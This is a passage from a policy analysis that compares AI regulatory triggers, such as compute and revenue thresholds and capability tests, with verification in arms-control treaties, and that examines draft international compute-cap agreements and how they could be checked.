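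The cost threshold would have loosened over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024, they would cost about $25 million a little over four years later. A developer could then use almost 4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. That protects small companies as computing gets cheaper, but a pathogen designed with a model's help is just as deadly if the model cost less to train.

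Total spending on AI research is harder to get around by rearranging the work, since it includes reinforcement learning, failed experiments and models that the company never releases. But it would need detailed accounting rules, because a large company could label its AI researchers as ordinary software engineers. A company that copied another developer's model might also spend very little. Transformer argues that spending tracks a model's performance less closely than compute does.

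Revenue is the easiest of these figures to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors, but it is also the least directly related to danger. Bommasani and colleagues were skeptical of generic thresholds based on the developer rather than the model, but SB 53 uses one, reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

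Suppose a startup raises $3 billion from investors and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but has not yet sold anything. Under SB 53, it would not count as a large frontier developer, so it would not have to produce a safety framework or summaries of the risks from internal use, even if its model were the most capable in the world. If it began selling access in January and earned $2 billion by December, those duties would not apply until the following year.

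## How did earlier treaties choose between harm and proxies?

Governments faced the choice between harm and proxies long before anyone counted training operations. Four arms control regimes made it in different ways.

| Regime | What governments feared | What they measured | What the measure missed | How they handled the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental Modification Convention | Storms, floods and earthquakes as weapons | The area, duration and severity of damage | Everything before the damage | Complaints to the UN Security Council, though nobody has made one |
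| Chemical Weapons Convention | Poison weapons | Named chemicals and their quantities | Poisons that aren't on the lists | A ban on any toxic chemical with a hostile purpose |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | More powerful nuclear warheads | The force of each test, estimated from seismic waves | Large warheads based on smaller tests | Better measurement, and later a treaty against all tests |
| Nuclear safeguards | A secret bomb | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Hidden material, and bombs that need less | Access to more sites and more of the supply chain |

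### A ban defined by its effects

During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the monsoon and wash out supply routes. The Environmental Modification Convention, or ENMOD, which opened for signature in 1977, bans the hostile use of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes. But it does so only if they have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" and destroy, damage or injure another party to the treaty. The negotiators recorded what these words meant in separate understandings, which the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1987) reprints:

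- **Widespread:** covering an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometers
- **Long-lasting:** lasting for months, or about a season
- **Severe:** doing serious or significant damage, or causing disruption on that scale, to people's lives, to natural or economic resources, or to anything else of value

Any one of the three conditions is enough. A flood that covered 500 square kilometers for two weeks would count as widespread even though it wasn't long-lasting. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions uses nearly the same words to protect the environment in war, but joins them with "and", so damage must meet all three.

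ENMOD has a harm trigger. It covers damage that occurs but not damage that is only predicted, as Jarose points out in *A Sleeping Giant*. It also bans only the use of environmental modification techniques, so a country can develop them freely. A country could even use them against a neighbor on a small scale, for instance by seeding clouds over 50 square kilometers for a week, if the effects weren't severe. According to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a history by the UN's disarmament office, governments tried to clarify or remove the three conditions on area, duration and severity during the negotiations and at later conferences, but never reached consensus.

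The understandings come close to a proxy in one place. They list phenomena such as earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in ocean currents, and assume that their hostile use would cause damage on the required scale, or could reasonably be expected to. The victim of an artificial earthquake therefore wouldn't have to measure the area affected, but the earthquake would still have to happen first.

A country that suspects a violation of the ENMOD treaty can complain to the Security Council. Nobody ever has, and nobody has brought a lawsuit under the treaty either, according to *ENMOD* (Murphy and Obregón Gieseken, 2026). The treaty has 78 parties, including every permanent member of the Security Council except France, and any of those four could veto action against itself. The parties last met to review the treaty in 1992. When the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted to meet again, fewer than ten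 said yes (ICRC, *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use*, 2026).

This silence may mean that the treaty has deterred everyone or, more simply, that nobody has learned how to make an earthquake. The best recent candidate for a violation is the 2023 destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka Dam, which affected about 7,300 square kilometers. Jarose argues that it probably broke the treaty if Russia did it on purpose. Both countries are parties, but Russia has a veto on the UN Security Council. Jarose thinks the treaty could still be useful as a basis for diplomatic pressure.

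The definition has remained useful because it doesn't name any technology. In 1992 the parties agreed that it could cover herbicides, and lawyers now discuss applying it to geoengineering, which hardly anyone considered practical in 1977. But under this definition, inspectors have nothing to look for before the damage occurs. A definition of AI catastrophe based on deaths would have the same strength and weakness.

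### A broad ban with lists attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a ban based on purpose with proxies that inspectors can check. It defines chemical weapons to include any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Diplomats call this the general-purpose criterion. Under it, chlorine is legal for treating water but becomes a chemical weapon when put in a bomb. Quantity is evidence of intent, because a laboratory testing antidotes might need a few grams of a nerve agent but almost certainly wouldn't need ten tonnes.

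Inspectors can't see what someone intends to do with a chemical, so the treaty attaches routine duties to three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. For most of the ingredients on Schedule 2, a country must declare any plant that handles more than one tonne a year, and plants that handle more than 10 tonnes can expect inspections. For the common industrial chemicals on Schedule 3, those thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes. The treaty also requires countries to declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year of an unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

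Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed, got past all of these checks. They contain phosphorus and fluorine, but the amount needed to kill someone is far below the 30-tonne threshold. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, explains that the OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011, when nobody could verify what had been published about their structure. In March 2018 someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A second incident with the same chemical killed someone that summer.

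A-234, the compound used on Skripal, was a chemical weapon under the general-purpose criterion even though it was not on any list. Because it was unlisted, countries did not have to declare stocks of it. They now do, according to Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020).

The updated list did not take effect until June 2020, 27 months after the attack. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals. Russia objected and made its own proposal, and members adopted most of both proposals in November 2019. The two families are very broad, and Kelle reports that they cover about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting variants that contain carbon rings.

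That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW (2020) confirmed that the poison resembled the newly listed chemicals but wasn't one of them. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. The ban covered this poison too, but it was hard to enforce. When 45 countries formally asked Russia for an explanation, it sent a long set of documents that didn't answer their questions.

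Navalny survived, but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments said that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body (Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026)). Russia replied that epibatidine falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. According to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, Russia argued that toxins belong only under the treaty on biological weapons, which has no inspectors. However, the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* includes toxins in the general definition of chemical weapons, although Schedule 1 names only two. Russia's argument is weak, but it would have been harder to make if the convention had listed epibatidine.

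An AI law could copy this structure by making it illegal to use any model to help with a mass-casualty attack, while requiring tests only of models above a compute threshold. The ban would still cover a dangerous model that was too small to require testing. But the lists would have to change much faster. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would increase about 37-fold in the 27 months that the Novichok amendment took (5^2.25 ≈ 37).

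### A limit that was hard to measure

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. They hoped to slow the development of more powerful warheads. The number came from political bargaining. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation recalls that the negotiators left the number to their leaders, and recalls expecting something like 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

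Each country had to estimate the other's tests from seismic waves that had traveled thousands of kilometers. The relationship is roughly

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

where a depends on the rock around and beneath the test site. Rock under the American site in Nevada absorbs more of the energy than the older, colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The same bomb therefore produces a stronger signal from Kazakhstan, and an analyst who uses Nevada's value of a will overestimate it. Doubling the yield adds only about 0.23 to the magnitude (0.75 × log₁₀ 2). An error of 0.23 in a is therefore enough to make a legal 150-kiloton test look like 300 kilotons.

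The Carter administration corrected for this in 1977. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the correction made tests that had looked like 300 kilotons legal on paper, and argued that the Soviet Union was probably cheating anyway. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to account properly for the differences in geology. *Lies that stopped a test ban* claimed that the accusations were known to be false when first made, because the right methods had been in the American scientific literature for years.

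The seismologists had the better argument about geology, but even a correct formula leaves random error. For example, a method that puts 95% of its estimates within a factor of two of the truth has more random error than one that gets within a factor of 1.3.

| True yield | Chance of appearing to break the limit, at a factor of 2 | At a factor of 1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 kilotons (legal) | 26% | 5% |
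| 200 kilotons (illegal) | 79% | 98% |

A country that carried out 20 legal tests of 120 kilotons would appear to have cheated about five times with the worse method and once with the better one.

The two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year wouldn't count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them (*Threshold Test Ban Treaty*). This allowed for a bomb that turned out stronger than its designers expected, but it didn't settle what to do when the two sides disagreed about how strong a bomb had been. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated this uncertainty and then called it a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring.

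*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes CORRTEX, the alternative that American officials favored. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing reveals the yield. In 1988 each country measured a test at the other's site, so seismologists could check their formula against explosions of known size. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of these experiments with bringing about the treaty's ratification in 1990, 16 years after the signing.

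By then the limit had proved a weak restraint on warheads. The American W88, which entered service in the late 1980s, has a yield of about 475 kilotons, more than three times what its designers could legally test. They had to rely on smaller explosions and calculation. AI developers similarly use small training runs to predict the results of large ones, so a cap on the size of a run would still let them work out much of what a larger one needs.

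The disputes over measurement could easily recur with AI. Epoch AI's estimates of undisclosed training compute are off by an average factor of 2.2, which is worse than the factor of two in the table. Two governments that wanted a compute limit could copy the 1988 experiments by measuring a few training runs together before the limit took effect. They would at least learn how far apart their estimates were before either accused the other of cheating.

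### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its inspectors work with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded." The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* reproduces this definition and the current values:

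- 8 kg of plutonium
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium with at least 20% of that isotope
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium

These are proxies calculated backwards from the feared outcome. The calculation starts with the amount of material a bomb needs and adds what a country would unavoidably lose in processing and manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The IAEA set its timing goals the same way, based on how long a country would need to turn each material into a weapon. It has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work.

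The figures don't cover every danger. The US government has disclosed that 4 kg of plutonium can be enough for a bomb. Measurement error matters more at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its accounts are accurate to 1%, the error can reach 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Counting declared material also doesn't reveal secret material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside the facilities they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol that gives it access to more places and information in countries that accept it.

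### The Iran deal's one-year target

In 2015 Iran and six other countries agreed on nuclear limits based on how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that it needed only two or three months, and they wanted to extend this to at least a year so that other governments would have time to respond. For ten years, the deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. For 15 years, Iran could enrich only to 3.67% uranium-235 and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, which contains about 203 kg of uranium.

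A simplified calculation shows why, under these limits, Iran would need a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. If each old centrifuge supplies about 0.9 units a year, 5,060 of them supply about 4,550. A bomb takes 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The work needed to produce this depends on the uranium Iran starts with.

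| Starting material | Work needed (units) | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium only | 5,360 | 14 months |
| Natural uranium and the permitted 203 kg at 3.67% | 4,400 | Just under 12 months |
| 840 kg of uranium at 3.67% | 1,460 | Under 4 months |
| 147 kg of uranium at 20% | 290 | About 3 weeks |

These figures assume that the centrifuges run perfectly and that Iran loses no time rearranging them, so the real times would be somewhat longer. They also show why the deal needed all three limits. With the same number of centrifuges but a larger stockpile, Iran would have been less than four months from a bomb's worth of material. With a stockpile enriched to 20%, it would have been about three weeks away, because most of the enrichment work is already done by that point.

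A secret enrichment plant would have invalidated the calculation, so the deal also had inspectors monitor Iran's uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. To run one, Iran would have needed secret supplies of both ore and centrifuges.

The limits gave early warning but didn't ensure an effective response. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In July 2019 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had exceeded the 300 kg limit on enriched uranium, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%. Other governments knew of these breaches before a harm trigger would have been met, but they failed to restore the deal.

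### Why the same calculation fails for computing power

A drafter could do the first half of this calculation for AI. Suppose a treaty aims to stop anyone from secretly completing a training run of 10^26 operations in less than a year. On Heim and Koessler's figures, such a run would take about 1.3 million chip-weeks on Nvidia A100 chips at 40% of their top speed, or about 25,000 chips running for a year. The treaty would therefore have to keep any unmonitored cluster below that size.

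The second half of the calculation would have to show that the danger begins at 10^26 operations. A nuclear bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material to sustain a chain reaction, and clever design can reduce that amount, but not to a few grams. No comparable physical law sets the number of operations needed for a model that can help a novice make a pathogen. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a sixty-fourth in four years. The same 25,000 chips could then produce an equally capable model in under six days. To preserve the one-year warning, the treaty would have to lower its limit to about 390 chips.

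Draft AI treaties acknowledge this weakness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) admits that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) calls compute thresholds "imperfect proxies" and requires a review at least once a year.

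Plutonium also stays scarce after someone has made a bomb. A country with 8 kg can make one or two bombs and then needs more. But someone who steals a trained model can copy it a thousand times without any more training, and can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Counting chips can therefore help prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, but is much less useful once one has escaped.

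The IAEA's reasoning about timing transfers better to AI, because it depends only on how quickly a developer can work and how quickly a government can respond. Suppose a developer could turn an ordinary model into a dangerous one in 90 days, and officials would need 30 days to stop it. If the developer started the day after filing a report, officials would need the next report within 60 days. SB 53 usually requires summaries of internal risks every three months, which would be too infrequent.

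## Which triggers could one state check in another?

A regulator in California can demand a company's records and fine the company if it refuses. A government that suspects a company in another country has no such power, and the host government may even be helping the company hide something. An international agreement therefore needs a trigger that each party can check on the others' territory. Each party also has to accept checks on itself, which means exposing commercial or military secrets and giving foreigners some say over what its companies do. Governments that distrust each other want more thorough checks but are also more reluctant to accept them.

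### What an inspector would have to see

| Trigger | What an inspector must see | What the inspected state gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | The damage, and evidence linking it to a particular model | Little before a disaster, then company and user records |
| Precursor event | Security logs and internal messages | Details of its companies' weaknesses |
| Risk | The evidence and reasoning behind an estimate | The last word on how dangerous its own models are |
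| Capability | The model, ideally with its weights and without safeguards | Access to some of its most valuable software |
| Deployment conditions | Public services and released weights, plus company systems for internal use | Almost nothing for public releases, but a lot for internal or military use |
| Training compute | Chips, buildings, power use and some record of what the chips did | The locations of data centers and some of their users' privacy |

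Harm is easy to notice but hard to attribute. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). To hold another country responsible under a treaty, Britain would have to establish which model the attackers used, who ran it and where. Much of that evidence could be on a foreign company's servers. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers after the Hugging Face breach, but a hostile government's laboratory would be unlikely to disclose its role.

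A precursor event inside a company may leave nothing for foreigners to notice. Australia didn't hear about the June breach of its Medicare portal until September, although the company responsible was in a friendly country. Informants could help, and Miotti's 2023 draft treaty includes a hotline between governments and protection for whistleblowers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also proposes that companies report incidents of harm, mainly to build support for a treaty, since the public may not back one until it sees concrete harm. These reports wouldn't trigger the treaty's main duties.

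Capability tests require the most sensitive access. An outsider can learn something by using a model as a customer would, but tests for the most serious dangers may require examining its weights or training it further. Scholefield and colleagues note that government safety institutes may be able to run such tests only on models from their own country, so they would have to accept each other's results. The American and British institutes have tested models together, but their countries are allies. The United States and China would each have to trust the other's results for the models it feared most. Inspectors also can't test a model that the host country keeps secret.

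*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects capability tests as the main trigger for another reason: they miss unknown ways for a model to fail. It would instead use them to adjust a compute limit, which regulators would lower if a new model matched older ones with less compute.

Some deployment conditions are public. Anyone with an internet connection can see that a company has released a model's weights, and a foreign regulator can open an account with a chat service. But a state that wanted to break a treaty would probably keep its best model for internal use.

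Compute leaves physical traces, because a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods under one set of nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could therefore start from factory records. Most proposals for AI treaties use compute as their trigger, partly for these reasons.

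### The MIRI agreement

The most complete compute-based draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues wrote it to halt progress toward such AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in all other countries.

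| What a developer or owner does | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Trains a model with more than 10^22 operations | Must report the run beforehand and get approval |
| Trains an existing model further, with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Trains any model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Keeps a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Must keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors |

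A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to disclose its training code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the site and check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Either country's inspectors could refuse permission for the run. They could read the data under supervision but couldn't take storage devices away. The agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if it saw something worrying.

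States would have 120 days to move every covered cluster into a declared facility. They would then update a register of the chips there at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction, so nobody could hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

### Where the figures come from

The limit on chips and the limits on training fit together. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. It is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves only half the top speed, so the two adjustments cancel out. The speed of 16 chips is then

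16 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that speed, someone with a small undeclared cluster could reach 10^22 operations and break the reporting rule in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10^24 and break the ban.

The ban starts far below today's frontier, at a hundredth of California's threshold and about a five-hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Even in 2025, it would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations.

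Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limited compute instead. They chose a level that they thought was safe with 2025 methods and that left some room for better ones. Models trained with about 10^22 operations had seemed harmless, and hobbyists were unlikely to exceed that figure by accident.

The separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 operations, and many of them had public weights. No inspector can stop people from using those models, but the limit could stop anyone from greatly improving them.

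Better training methods would gradually undermine all of these figures, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. Governments would enforce this restriction through interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The restriction is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify, since a researcher can work on an idea without a data center.

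### Finding hidden chips

Lower compute limits leave a larger safety margin but are harder to enforce. The table combines Scher and colleagues' views on finding clusters of different sizes with the time each cluster would need, assuming the chips work together without losing efficiency.

| H100 chips in a hidden cluster | Can governments find it? | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 |
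| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |

A cluster of 1,000 chips might escape notice and could break MIRI's ban in 12 days. The same cluster would have to stay hidden for more than three years to break a ban set at 10^26.

For small clusters, other countries would depend heavily on the host government's own police, sales records and reporting laws. This works if the host is trying to comply. If it isn't, other countries would have to rely on whistleblowers, their own spies and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites.

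In the MIRI draft, a council of the United States and China approves challenge inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft from If Anyone Builds It, gives the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. No country could veto an inspection under that version, but the United States and China would have to let other countries outvote them on access to their data centers, which either would probably find very hard to accept.

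A country or company could also spread the work across many sites. If 100 clusters of 16 chips trained one model together without losing efficiency, they would reach 10^24 operations in about a week. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $50 million. In practice they would lose some efficiency, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. In one such project, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognize. Under MIRI's draft, chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are, but an inspector would still have to find them.

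### Two alternatives to MIRI's draft

Miotti's draft also bans training above 10^24 operations, but it requires regulation of training from 10^21 operations, which 16 H100s could reach in about 18 hours. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise only to negotiate later over outside inspectors and an international agency. That makes the treaty easier to sign, but at first nobody could check the reports.

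Miotti's draft bans possessing and using a model as well as developing it, so a government would have to make sure that nobody in the country kept a copy of DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download. The draft also defines an operation as a 32-bit one, but developers now do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a lawyer could argue that such a run contains hardly any operations. MIRI's draft closes this gap by counting the 16-bit equivalent or every operation, whichever is higher.

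Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which crossing a compute threshold leads to an audit instead of a ban. They don't choose a number, and the proposals they review range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. They would also test models above it during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the governments would have to make sure development paused.

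This treaty would interfere less with harmless models than MIRI's ban would, because a large model that passed its audit could go ahead. But inspectors would need to find the training run and also get access to the model, so they would face the problems of verifying both compute and capability. If each institute tested only its own country's models, China would have to accept the United States' judgment that an American model was safe, and vice versa.

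### Checking compute with today's technology

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, finds that compute rules have relied on figures that developers report themselves. None of the governments it examines (the EU, the United States and the UK) had an independent technical way to check whether those figures were accurate or whether a developer had left out a training run.

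The survey rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control computing hardware. Governments could already use cloud companies' billing records, power data, customs records and visits to data centers. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work, and power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

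Power use is an especially weak clue to training near MIRI's limits. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, more than half the amount at which MIRI's ban begins. The training drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, roughly as much as 120 American homes.

The tools a treaty needs most are the least developed. A tamper-resistant meter that counts operations on the chip itself would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so governments that started now would wait five and a half to eight years.

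Locating chips is easier. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The survey cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a similar method for checking whether a chip is busy. An auditor sends challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply suggests that the chip may be taking part in an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the computation, which protects the owner's secrets. But a busy chip may only be running a model that answers customers' questions, so the auditor would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

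For now, inspectors could check a declared cluster's location and chip count much more reliably than they could count the operations in a training run. A treaty that limited cluster size would therefore be easier to verify than one that limited only training compute, which may be why MIRI's draft limits both.

### Inspectors in ordinary businesses

A low limit on computing power affects many organizations besides the companies that build frontier models. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A hospital with a slightly larger cluster would have to keep it in a declared facility. If the hospital used more than 10^22 operations to train a model on patient records, it would normally have to show its code and data to officials from two foreign governments (or one, if the hospital was American or Chinese). By contrast, in his 2023 order, President Biden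 asked cloud companies to report only clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s by MIRI's measure.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Puri's warning that lowering compute limits enough to block attacks by small models "would significantly disrupt many non-nefarious academic and business AI use cases". MIRI's draft allows exemptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses that the technical body considers safe, but the United States or China could veto these exemptions. Countries that did not join would lose access to AI chips. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility that was developing superintelligence. Many governments would see this as American and Chinese control over their industry.

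Under a treaty with only a harm trigger, each government would be responsible for mass deaths caused by AI operating from its territory, and no inspector would visit a hospital or a university beforehand. But the treaty would do little to prevent the first catastrophe. It would also deter less than domestic liability does, because no court could force a nuclear power to pay.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive measures. A treaty that interfered less at first could therefore lead to much more interference later.

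This is a strong argument against waiting for harm, but it doesn't show that the limits have to be as low as 10^22 operations or 16 chips. A limit of 10^26 operations would also apply before any harm and would affect only a few companies. Its main drawback is that it would allow whatever developers could achieve below that figure, and they can achieve more each year.

### The Manchester Compact

Governments are a long way from signing anything like these drafts. In September 2026, Burnham said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to broker a global agreement on AI and presented the country as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports. On November 30 he called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

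- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it

None of these includes a number, a test or a list of events. Reporting incidents comes closest to a trigger, but the Prime Minister's Office doesn't define an incident or say what "quick" means. The same announcement is more precise about domestic law, describing a cybersecurity bill that would require organizations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

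The missing definitions may come soon, because Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. But Britain has no AI statute to offer as a model, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces AI legislation.

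The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations applies in 27 countries, which shows that a group of governments can agree on a measurable trigger. But those countries share a regulator and a court, and the G20 has neither. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

MIRI suggests that those two countries could begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would notify each other before major training runs and jointly test ways to verify limits. Before giving notice, they would have to agree on how much computing makes a run "major". That threshold would be a measurable trigger, even if crossing it required only a notification.

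## How can the triggers be combined?

A notice before a major training run tells a government that a large model is coming, but not whether it will be dangerous. To find out, the government needs a second trigger, such as a capability test. A law can combine two triggers in three basic ways:

- **Alternative:** either trigger is enough, so the law misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones.
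- **Joint:** the law requires both, so it covers fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones.
- **Sequential:** crossing one threshold, usually for compute, leads to a check on the other.

If a duty applies only to models that meet both triggers, the joint and sequential arrangements cover the same models. The sequential arrangement is cheaper because only models that meet the compute threshold have to be tested. It also lets a law impose some duties on those models before they are tested.

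### The two versions of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 switched from alternative triggers to joint ones within weeks. The May 2024 text covered models that either exceeded 10^26 operations or were likely to match a 2024 model that did. By June 5, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had replaced the second test with a cost above $100 million, and a model had to exceed both the cost and compute thresholds.

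To see the difference, suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2028, and that the state did not change the compute threshold.

| Hypothetical model trained in 2028 | Cost | May 2024 text | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 10^24 operations, as capable as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 | $1.25 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations | $50 million | Covered | Not covered |
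| 6 × 10^26 operations | $150 million | Covered | Covered |

The May text would have covered more models every year, because it compared them with the technology of 2024. By 2028 a university might have been able to afford the cheapest model in the table. Covering more models is good if the abilities of a 2024 frontier model are dangerous, but wasteful if they turn out to be harmless. Developers would also have had to predict a model's performance from its planned compute, which is harder than counting operations.

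Critics complained that *SB 1047* would burden small developers. In its analysis of the bill, an Assembly committee responded that the cost condition limited the requirements to models costing more than $100 million.

### A hypothetical with 1,000 models

Suppose developers release 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. All the figures here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A compute threshold flags 18 of the dangerous models and 180 of the other 980. A capability test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the rest. Assume also that the test's errors are independent of a model's compute.

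If regulators test only the 198 models above the compute threshold, they catch about 16 of the 18 dangerous ones (90%) and wrongly flag 18 of the 180 harmless ones (10%). If they test every model, they catch 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 98 of the 980 harmless ones.

If either signal is enough, a dangerous model goes undetected only if both miss it. The compute threshold misses two dangerous models, and the test would miss 10% of those, or 0.2 on average. The false alarms are the 180 harmless models above the threshold plus 10% of the 800 below it, or 260 in all.

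| Rule | Dangerous models caught, out of 20 | False alarms | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute alone | 18 | 180 | None |
| Compute, then a test | About 16 | 18 | 198 |
| A test for every model | 18 | 98 | 1,000 |
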